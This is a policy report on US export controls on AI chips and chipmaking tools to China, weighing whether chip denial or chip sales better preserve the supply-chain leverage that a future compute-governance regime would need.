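# Chinese chip independence and the reach of future AI compute governance

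## How the supply of AI chips came to be a means of control

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI systems, and to the machines that make those chips. American officials justify the restrictions on military and competitive grounds. Over roughly the same years, a group of AI researchers and policy writers proposed that governments use the same points of control to limit dangerous AI development, by tracking AI chips and attaching conditions to them. They call this compute governance, where "compute" is short for the computing power that AI systems need.

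Restricting China's access to AI chips and enforcing AI rules through the chip supply depend on the same handful of companies, and the first may undermine the second. If a refusal to sell, as distinct from selling on conditions, drove China to replace every foreign chip, tool and program with a domestic one, rules that work through Western hardware or data centres could not constrain Chinese AI. Analysts disagree about how likely that is, whether selling the chips would prevent it, and how much supply matters if Beijing agrees to rules for its own reasons.

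### From a design to a data centre

The H100, a processor that the Californian company Nvidia released in 2022, is a convenient chip to follow because analysts still count AI compute in H100s. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factory. Two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for the electronic design automation (EDA) software that Nvidia's engineers use to lay out the circuits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI developers use, at over 90%. The paper's market figures date from 2020 to 2023, around the time the controls began.

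Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, meaning a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon in a chip factory, or fab. Few companies can do this at the leading edge. In 2020, by Sastry and colleagues' figures, TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. (The nanometre label once gave the size of a feature on the chip. Now it only ranks generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a more advanced one.)

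TSMC in turn relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. China has imported DUV machines but cannot buy EUV ones. Fabs also need equipment to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material, and American suppliers such as Applied Materials compete with Japanese companies to sell it.

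The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. The main makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Some experts regard HBM as a key obstacle to China's own production of advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory on one base. TSMC does much of this work, and specialist assembly and test companies do some of the rest. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Taiwan's Foxconn then build the packaged chips into machines, which data-centre operators install by the thousand. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate compute rental outside China.

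Several of these steps are chokepoints because so few suppliers perform them that a government with authority over those suppliers can cut others off. Taiwan has authority over TSMC, the Netherlands over ASML, South Korea over Samsung and SK Hynix, and Japan over its toolmakers. The United States claims authority beyond its own firms. Under its foreign direct product rule, American export law can cover an item that a foreign company makes abroad if the company used American technology, software or equipment to make it. A chip that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can therefore need an American licence. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, extended the rule to any firm making chips for Huawei with American technology. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking tools and memory, which brought South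 Korean firms operating in China under the rule. The Congressional Research Service cites a November 2024 Reuters report that Washington had ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips to China.

The United States still needs its allies to restrict the supply of chipmaking tools. It negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on these tools with its own, but the Congressional Research Service notes that differences in coverage and licensing remain. In April 2026, two senators and a representative introduced a bill partly aimed at those differences, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from a Washington advocacy institute.

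### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). The formula multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually do more operations when each number has fewer bits. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score in either format, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one instead of the other.

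When BIS's October 2022 rule restricted Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100, Nvidia made versions for China called the H800 and A800. To stay under the rule's limits, it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS gave TPP a larger role by rewriting the test around TPP and performance density (roughly, TPP per unit of chip area), which brought the H800 and A800 under control too.

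TPP leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference (running a trained model). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores but kept its fast memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China only if a chip has a TPP below 21,000, which an H100 is well under, and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

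The same unit can measure whole data centres. A November 2026 rule sets an aggregate threshold of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. TechCrunch calculated a similar figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeated.

### Chips, tools and rented compute

Washington's "chip controls" restrict three separate things, some much more strictly than others.

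The most familiar controls are those on finished chips. A seller needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to China, and for most of the time the controls have been in force, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has refused applications by default. It has made exceptions, including for the H20 in 2025 and the more powerful H200 in 2026.

Restrictions on chipmaking tools, and on related software and memory, have the longer-term aim of keeping China from making the chips it cannot buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to limit both China's purchase of chips and its ability to manufacture them. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's summary of the December 2024 package, lists the aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The restrictions are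 far from complete, however, because equipment for older generations of chips remains largely available to Chinese buyers. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to a peak of $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell almost 40% to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to census data reported by the Congressional Research Service. These data omit American sales that pass through third countries.

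Remote use is the newest of the three. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre by renting time on them over the internet. For years BIS advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, advice quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention rental. Meanwhile, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording covered rental all along, and its November 2026 rule explicitly requires licences for large-scale remote use.

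In outline, the main American steps since 2022 are these:

- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, and for tools bound for advanced Chinese fabs.
- **October 2023:** BIS brings Nvidia's modified chips under control and extends licensing to companies abroad with Chinese parents.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds HBM and more tools, and puts 140 Chinese companies and organisations on its Entity List, the register of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence.
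- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It exempts 18 partner countries, caps the computing power that most others can import, and presumes refusal for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announces in May 2025 that it will not enforce the rule, and formally rescinds it in November 2026.
- **April to August 2025:** BIS requires a licence for the H20, then approves sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
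- **May to July 2025:** BIS restricts EDA software, then lifts the restriction after China agrees to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.
- **September to November 2025:** BIS extends Entity List controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspends the change until 9 November 2026.
- **January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.
- **November 2026:** BIS requires licences for large-scale remote use of chips by Chinese companies.

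The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for eighteen months after the May 2025 press release, which announced non-enforcement and a planned rescission. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, clarifies this sequence. Many accounts from 2025 mistakenly describe the rule as already rescinded.

The swaps of 2025, especially the exchange of design software for magnets, suggest that chip controls had become something to bargain with in a trade dispute. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) similarly describes a shift from using export controls mainly for national security to using them as a tool of foreign policy.

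### Why AI governance writers took an interest

Writers on AI safety settled on chips by ruling out the other inputs to AI. An AI system needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can easily copy data, published algorithms and finished models, and a government that tries to call them back will fail. Sastry and colleagues cite the failed American attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. They give four reasons why compute is different.

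Computing power is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building with a very large electricity supply. It is excludable because a chip that one person is using is not available to another, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. The supply chain is also concentrated, as described above, so a government can act on a few firms instead of millions of users.

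A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can put a rough ceiling on what it could have trained by a given date, and no similar calculation is possible for talent or ideas. For example, in October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025). At its full theoretical speed, an H100 would need about 1.17 million days to perform that many operations, so 10,000 of them would need 117 days. Real clusters run well below full speed and would take longer.

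Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government could do with such knowledge: see who is building what, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules against developers who break them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines features in the chip itself that would report its location, measure the compute used in a training run, or stop the chip from working without a valid licence. Such rules could leave most of the electronics industry unaffected, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

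Control over chips can be used to weaken a competitor, which is how much of Washington understands it, or to make AI safer by monitoring or limiting the most dangerous training runs, whoever carries them out. In *Export Control Loopholes*, testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, ranks controls on chips and tools among the strongest instruments America has in its technological competition with China. A given rule may serve both purposes, but they need different things from the hardware. Keeping a chip out of China helps weaken a competitor, but a safety regime that works through features in the chip then can't use it to monitor or limit training in a Chinese data centre. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for export controls, though they concede that governments would want extremely high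 confidence before rolling any back.

The rest of this report is about how far Chinese chip independence would damage the safety purpose. Two of the four properties would largely survive, because a Huawei chip is as physical as an Nvidia one and a large Chinese data centre draws at least as much power as an American one. But the West would lose its ability to exclude others from access to chips, and supply would no longer be concentrated in companies that answer to Washington and its allies. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed decoupling among the risks of compute governance and warned that the supply chain could change.

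## The case that denying chips gives up later leverage

The warning about decoupling becomes an argument against refusing to sell China AI chips if one accepts four premises:

1. Denial leads China to build a domestic stack (its own chip design, fabrication, memory, packaging, tools and software) sooner than it otherwise would.
2. Foreign chokepoints will not reach that stack.
3. The instruments of a future safety regime work through those chokepoints.
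4. Such a regime has to reach Chinese compute to be worth having.

If all four claims are true, refusing to sell chips now gives up leverage that governments will need later, when AI systems may be dangerous enough to justify limits on training. Most people who make part of this argument do not make all of it. Nvidia and American officials talk mainly about losing the Chinese market, and not all writers who want limits on Chinese training runs want to sell China chips.

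The argument is strongest when it concerns only finished chips, because a ban on chips hands customers to Chinese chipmakers, while a ban on chipmaking tools makes it harder for them to serve those customers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), the interviewer called it "precisely backwards" to limit chip sales while letting China buy chipmaking equipment. Someone can therefore oppose chip denial and still support tool controls. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, those controls have significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

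### How a ban finds customers for Chinese chips

Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest account of what the controls added. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014 and aimed to meet 70% of domestic demand from domestic production by the end of 2025, but it reached about 30%. A bigger obstacle than funding was that Chinese companies mostly preferred foreign chips because they worked better, and decades of official pressure did little to change that.

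The controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to switch to domestic chips. A buyer who compares a Huawei chip with an Nvidia chip on performance alone will choose Nvidia, but one who fears that the Nvidia supply might stop next year may buy the weaker chip as insurance. Those purchases bring Huawei revenue and fault reports from users, which help it improve the next version. According to CSIS, the controls are "coordinating customer demand" with the plans of Chinese suppliers, which industrial policy had failed to do.

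According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from about 10–15% before the controls tightened to 35% in 2025. CSIS thinks these gains probably come from equipment for older generations of chips. It also lists government mandates and better domestic products among the reasons Chinese buyers of older chips now prefer local ones. The figures fit the claim that denial speeds up localisation, but they do not separate the effect of denial from those other causes.

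Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has made the same claim for years. At a trade show in May 2025, he told reporters that export controls gave Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia CEO*. Some people outside the industry agree. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, to reduce its economic incentive to speed up its own chip development. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society would go further and lift the controls on memory chips altogether, according to a critical summary in Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*.

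### From a faster industry to one out of reach

China's chip industry could grow faster without becoming independent. It could make many more chips each year and still need Dutch lithography machines or American software, and the governments that control those supplies would keep their leverage.

Independence would remove that leverage for legal and practical reasons. Suppose Huawei designs a processor with Chinese software, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes it with Chinese tools and combines it with Chinese memory. The foreign direct product rule would not apply because no American technology is involved, and no company in the supply chain would answer to a government that might order it to stop.

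The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* treats Chinese chip independence as already achieved, describing an ecosystem "totally independent of Western influence". That goes well beyond CSIS's account, in which the controls have so far kept Chinese fabs from moving past the 7-nanometre generation. The argument can hold without independence today, but only if China eventually replaces every essential layer, because any layer it could not replace would remain a chokepoint.

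### What a safety regime would lose

The safety premises appear most clearly in *The Closing Window* (2026) by Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett asks what would make it impossible for governments to restrain AI development if they later decided to. The regime he has in mind would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production closely to ensure that new chips went only there.

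Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" because it makes this tracking feasible. If China had a separate supply chain, inspectors would also have to count the output of Chinese fabs, and they would need Beijing's permission to enter them.

Requiring chips to report their location or use raises a similar difficulty, because a government needs authority over the chips' designers. It also needs to act early, because changes to AI hardware take a long time to reach commercial production, as O'Gara and colleagues stress. If Chinese developers switched to Huawei chips during those years, the reporting mechanism would be built into chips they no longer bought.

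Rented compute is the most flexible instrument. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that a cloud company already knows how much compute each customer uses and can tighten or loosen access as risks change. With sales, by contrast, "once exported, chips cannot be retracted". But a Chinese developer with enough domestic chips does not need a foreign cloud company.

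Barnett gives two reasons why the regime has to cover China. A catastrophically dangerous system would threaten everyone wherever it was built, and states will probably not hold back for long unless they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. He also estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run, which makes training much easier to police than use. A regime that could not monitor Chinese training runs would be unable to police AI at that stage in the country most likely to rival the United States.

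Barnett nevertheless rejects the conclusion that Washington should sell chips to China. He wants export controls on chipmaking tools to keep fabrication in few countries, and he would allow the tools to spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime. He also thinks chips already sold and distributed are considerably harder to track than new production, so every extra sale adds a safety risk. Sastry and colleagues come closer to the full argument, since they think restricting China's access to chips makes decoupling more likely. But they expect a separate supply chain to be extremely difficult to build, and they do not treat the risk of decoupling as a reason to allow more sales.

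### Why renewed sales would not undo the loss

An official can lift a chip ban in a day, but the industry that grew up under it would remain. Most of the cost of a fab comes before it makes its first chip, so once the owner has paid for the building and tools, it makes sense to keep running them even if better foreign chips come back on sale. Its engineers would also still know how to make the process work.

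Software may be the hardest part to reverse. Huang told Stratechery that a platform with many users attracts developers, whose programs make the platform more useful and attract more buyers. Nvidia has benefited from this feedback loop for years through CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. If Chinese developers had to rewrite their programs for Huawei's chips, the same loop would start to benefit Huawei, and Nvidia would have to persuade them to switch back.

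Resuming sales after a ban would also not restore Chinese buyers' confidence in relying on American chips. The Washington Times (2026) attributes Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for Nvidia's H200 partly to repeated rounds of controls, from which Chinese firms learned that their access could end abruptly. These firms may prefer an adequate domestic chip to a better one that might become unavailable.

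Barnett rates losing the ability to track new chip production as "difficult" to reverse, a step below his "almost impossible" rating for undoing algorithmic progress. That seems about right, because Beijing could still agree to let inspectors into its fabs. But the power to impose terms without Beijing's agreement would be very hard to recover.

### Market share and safety reach

Huang makes a commercial version of the argument. In the Stratechery interview, he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said that the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip had forced the company to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and forgo $15 billion in sales. He worried more that a Chinese platform would spread abroad once it had matured at home.

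He repeated this on 1 December 2026, in prepared remarks for a closed-door congressional interview. Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* quotes him as saying that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to build scale. He accepted that national security must set limits on sales. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that the same remarks answered questions about possible diversion of chips through an Nvidia customer, so he was defending his company's conduct as well as offering policy advice.

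Nvidia's immediate financial stake in selling to China has shrunk. Financial Express reported that licensed sales of Hopper chips, including the H200, to China brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That was about 2% of the company's revenue, and Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without saying why. It has a much larger long-term stake in keeping Chinese developers on CUDA.

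American officials who defended sales also spoke mostly about markets. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, said that the January 2026 policy on the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) lists Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, among those who favour exporting American technology at scale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier defended H20 sales by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. These officials were defending their own administration's policy, which also raises money through a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China.

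A large market share does not guarantee leverage. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win back China if China could do the same things without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice will take the only one they have. That is a reasonable answer about sales, but it is a serious problem for the safety argument, because a customer who buys Nvidia chips for convenience can switch when Washington attaches unwelcome conditions. A month later, Huang said on television that China already had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If he is right, Washington has little leverage left to preserve, even though Nvidia could still lose a market.

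The only supplier of an irreplaceable part might earn little from China and still have great influence there. Someone who wanted to sell chips for safety reasons would therefore care less about revenue than about which Chinese needs stayed unmet and what conditions came with each sale. The conditions Financial Express lists for the January policy are a cap on volume, checks on buyers and testing in the United States. None of these would make a chip report where it was or what it was doing.

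### What continued sales would have to achieve

For sales to preserve leverage, China would have to remain dependent, and the United States would have to be able to use that dependence.

There are good reasons to doubt that China's dependence on American chips would last. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, says Beijing buys foreign chips when it suits and subsidises domestic ones regardless, because it expects that Washington could cut it off at any time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, partly because smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce. Patel gave the example of Tesla and Apple, which sold excellent products in China without holding back local rivals. Huang answered that computing platforms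 are much harder to switch away from than cars, and cited the long lives of the x86 and ARM processor families.

Chip sales might only delay Chinese independence, in which case the leverage they preserve would depend on when a safety regime began. Suppose, for illustration, that China would become independent in 2032 under denial and in 2037 with continued sales. It would be dependent under either policy in 2030 and independent under either in 2040, so selling would preserve leverage only for a regime that began between 2032 and 2037. The extra chips would also add to the compute that the regime was supposed to govern.

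*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes matching exported chips to the performance of China's own widely available ones and capping their number, so that American companies could compete for Chinese customers without greatly increasing China's total compute. This might keep some developers on American software, though China would be buying only the kind of chip it could already make.

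Even lasting dependence gives limited control over chips that China already has. Washington could stop new chips and software updates, but an ordinary H200 in a Chinese data centre would keep running. Pressure would build over several years as the hardware aged. A provider of rented compute, by contrast, can cut off a customer immediately. Barnett recommends promoting cloud access over direct sales to small buyers, mainly because it keeps chips in a few large data centres that governments can track. The leverage argument therefore favours renting compute to Chinese developers over selling them chips.

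Using the leverage is also risky, because a threat to stop supplies would give Chinese firms the same reason to switch to domestic chips that the 2022 controls did. The threat would work best if Beijing believed that accepting safety conditions would keep the chips coming, and the reversals over the H20 have made that harder to believe.

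## The case that denial preserves leverage

Defenders of denial argue that selling China more chips will not keep it dependent, because Beijing decided long ago to do without foreign ones. They think China is held back because it cannot buy the best chipmaking tools. Most of them want to protect an American lead in AI. Barnett would also keep the tools scarce, but he wants governments to be able to stop dangerous training runs, whoever is ahead.

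### Plans older than the controls

According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, Beijing identified lithography as a strategic technology in its 2006 long-term science plan. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for integrated circuits to back fabs, toolmakers and chip designers. Its 2015 industrial strategy, Made in China 2025, called for progress in chip design and packaging, and the five-year plan for 2016–2020 listed integrated circuits among the industries to cultivate. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) cites much of this record to argue that Washington did not provoke the drive for self-sufficiency, because American chip controls only began to take shape after 2019.

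Beijing also tried to create customers through an order known as 3-5-2, which gave government agencies and many state-owned companies three years to get rid of all foreign technology. According to Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, 2025), Huawei was preparing to sell these customers a 7-nanometre AI chip made by TSMC, but Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Nvidia benefited. A protected market for Chinese AI chips was therefore taking shape two years before the October 2022 controls, but Huawei missed it because it had no factory to make its chips.

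Beijing's self-sufficiency policy predates the 2022 controls, but American pressure, which also began before 2022, may have made Beijing pursue it harder. In a paper on Huawei's smartphones, CSIS described the controls on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and on Huawei in 2019 as a landmark for China's national security community, although self-sufficiency was already a top industrial policy. The five-year plan for 2021–2025, which came after both, names chip design software, key equipment and high-purity materials as research targets. Beijing's third chip fund gave priority to chipmaking tools after the controls escalated. Beijing would probably have funded a chip industry anyway, but the controls seem to have influenced which parts it funded first.

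Defenders of denial can also point to China's response when the United States relaxed its controls. By June 2026, months after the United States had moved to allow H200 sales, Chinese officials had told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers and fabs to buy half their tools domestically, according to Perry World House. This is good evidence that renewed sales do not stop substitution, but weaker evidence about what uninterrupted sales would have done, since Chinese buyers had by then been through several rounds of controls.

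### Why chip bans and tool bans pull in opposite directions

Chip bans raise demand for Chinese chips and tool bans limit their supply, so the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose Chinese developers want a million AI chips a year and Chinese fabs can make 200,000. With no bans, developers import the other 800,000. If Washington bans only the chips, developers have to order those 800,000 from Chinese fabs. Prices rise, the fabs spend the extra revenue on foreign tools, and after a few years they might make 700,000 chips a year. If Washington bans the tools as well, prices still rise, but the fabs can't buy the tools they need to expand. Output stays near 200,000, and most developers go without, smuggle chips or rent them abroad. If Washington bans only the tools, developers keep importing 800,000 chips because nobody in China can supply them.

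The starting figures are close to real ones that Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, cited in AI Frontiers in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had reportedly imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally in 2024. Miller argues that tool controls help explain why Chinese companies still wanted so many American chips. If so, withholding tools has done more than selling chips to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's hardware, the outcome Huang says he wants.

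Miller compares AI chips with less advanced chips, for which China could freely buy manufacturing tools. Chinese production of these chips grew so much that Western companies expected lower profits and invested less. China now makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Miller thinks the same would have happened with AI chips if Washington had not persuaded the Dutch to block SMIC's first EUV machine, due in 2019. SMIC would probably have bought many more and become second only to TSMC in advanced chips.

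The comparison is also a problem for the case for selling chips, because Chinese production of older chips grew even though foreign companies could sell them in China throughout. The test is imperfect, though, because older chips are easier to make and Chinese fabs make them largely on imported machines. Foreign toolmakers therefore kept some leverage over the industry even as foreign chipmakers lost ground.

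How much a tool ban can still achieve depends mainly on lithography. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House hearing that China relies on ASML's immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, for all its advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and he argued for tighter limits on those machines (Ball 2025). The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese chipmakers had imported 343 of them by early 2026, including about 90 in each of the previous two years (Tom's Hardware, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*).

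In *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk interview, CTS co-founder Nick Brown estimated what those machines could produce, assuming that China learns to make its own etching and deposition tools but not lithography machines. He put China's output at roughly a tenth of America's through 2035, even if it used every immersion machine it owned only for AI chips. If it kept importing machines at the 2024–25 rate, it could come near parity within ten years in some scenarios.

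The second estimate may already be out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, but cautions that nobody can reconstruct the CTS import figures from ASML's published accounts. Lithography has also not always been the tightest constraint. Allen's industry sources told him in December 2024 that SMIC had stockpiled enough lithography machines but was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. SMIC then got those tools from other Chinese fabs, including two whose owners had told American suppliers that the fabs would make only older chips.

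Because of such transfers, AEI, another Washington think tank, wants a presumption of refusal for all of China instead of rules for particular buyers. The MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill on chipmaking equipment, would bar sales of most of the DUV machines that China can still buy. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. Congress had not decided by early December.

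### Chips already in China

Brown told ChinaTalk that once the United States exports a chip, it loses its leverage over that chip and keeps leverage only over later shipments. On this view, selling chips that nobody can locate, limit or switch off increases China's compute but not anyone's control over it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of training compute in the short term. CNAS (2026) adds that while chips are scarce, every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. That matters if the goal is to stay ahead of China, but much less if the goal is to limit large training runs everywhere.

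Denial is similarly weak as a source of leverage because a government that already refuses to sell has nothing left to withdraw. It can offer to resume sales in exchange for safety commitments, but FDD, which supports denial, expects Beijing to "pocket any export control relaxation" and keep replacing American technology. If that is right, the offer would achieve little. Denial would then mostly limit how much compute China has, which is useful but is not the same as influence over what China does with it.

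Denial also drives some buyers to smugglers. In the year when China could legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to reporting by The Information that Allen cites. After Washington banned both chips, the same outlet found eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Barnett considers smuggling a particular threat to a future regime because smuggled chips may leave no financial or supply-chain records for inspectors to follow. FDD replies that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches that are hard to build into large systems. That is less reassuring for safety than for competition, because inspectors would still have to find the chips.

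A licensed sale to a known buyer at least leaves a record. The best outcome for tracking would be for no chips to reach China, whether sold or smuggled, but enforcement so far has not come close to that. In practice, denying sales means China gets fewer chips than it would under licensing, but some of them are hidden.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett's August 2026 paper lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: failures to track or monitor hardware, methods that make limits on training compute less effective, the creation or release of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He also rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

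| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; growing influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new AI methods and models that gain ability from longer running; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can operate and spread without people |

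The ratings behind Barnett's advice are his own judgement. He says world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might in a crisis, and he cites the American and Soviet inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties as a precedent. A government can change its mind about inspectors in weeks but can't bring a dispersed chip industry back into a few facilities that quickly, so it makes sense to protect the supply chain before anyone has agreed to inspections. Barnett also thinks no one will recognise the point of no return until it has passed, so he wants governments to maintain tool controls now.

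One reply is that an independent Chinese industry could still be concentrated in a few plants. According to CSIS, a single SMIC plant in Shanghai had China's only active 7-nanometre production line in early 2025. Monitoring a handful of Chinese fabs would add somewhat to inspectors' work, but the load would be manageable. The larger loss would be the power to cut those fabs off if Beijing refused to admit inspectors.

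Algorithmic progress may also reduce the leverage that a concentrated supply chain provides. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, in three years a model that takes 100,000 processors to train today would take about 3,700. Governments would find it much harder to account for every cluster of that size, even if only a few factories made the chips. Barnett accepts this, and the regime he proposes would restrict research as well as hardware.

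### A slower domestic stack is still a domestic stack

Allen wants tight controls on both chips and tools, but he expects less from them than most supporters do. He thinks they can "at best slow and disrupt" the efforts of Huawei and SMIC, and that the United States should not expect a lead of more than a year or two even with very aggressive controls. He takes seriously the claim Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made to Xi Jinping in February 2025 that Huawei and more than 2,000 other companies would make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. He also describes how Washington wasted some of its own effort when its plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024 but took effect only in December, and Huawei stockpiled enough memory for at least a year.

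For someone who wants America to win a race, a year or two may matter a great deal. A safety regime faces a harder problem, because it would limit training at a fixed amount of compute rather than at some distance behind the leader. If Brown is right that tool denial could hold China to a tenth of American output, that tenth would still far exceed the 10,000 to 100,000 processors that Barnett says a leading model may need. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that competition depends on whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory. He thought it probably could for the largest training runs of the time, but expected this to become much harder by 2030, when a single model might need millions of chips.

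Chinese products can displace foreign ones without matching them. ITIF (2025) describes China's aim as technology good enough to replace imports. Geopolitical Monitor argues that even a partial move to Huawei's chips shifts engineers' effort and habits away from American technology.

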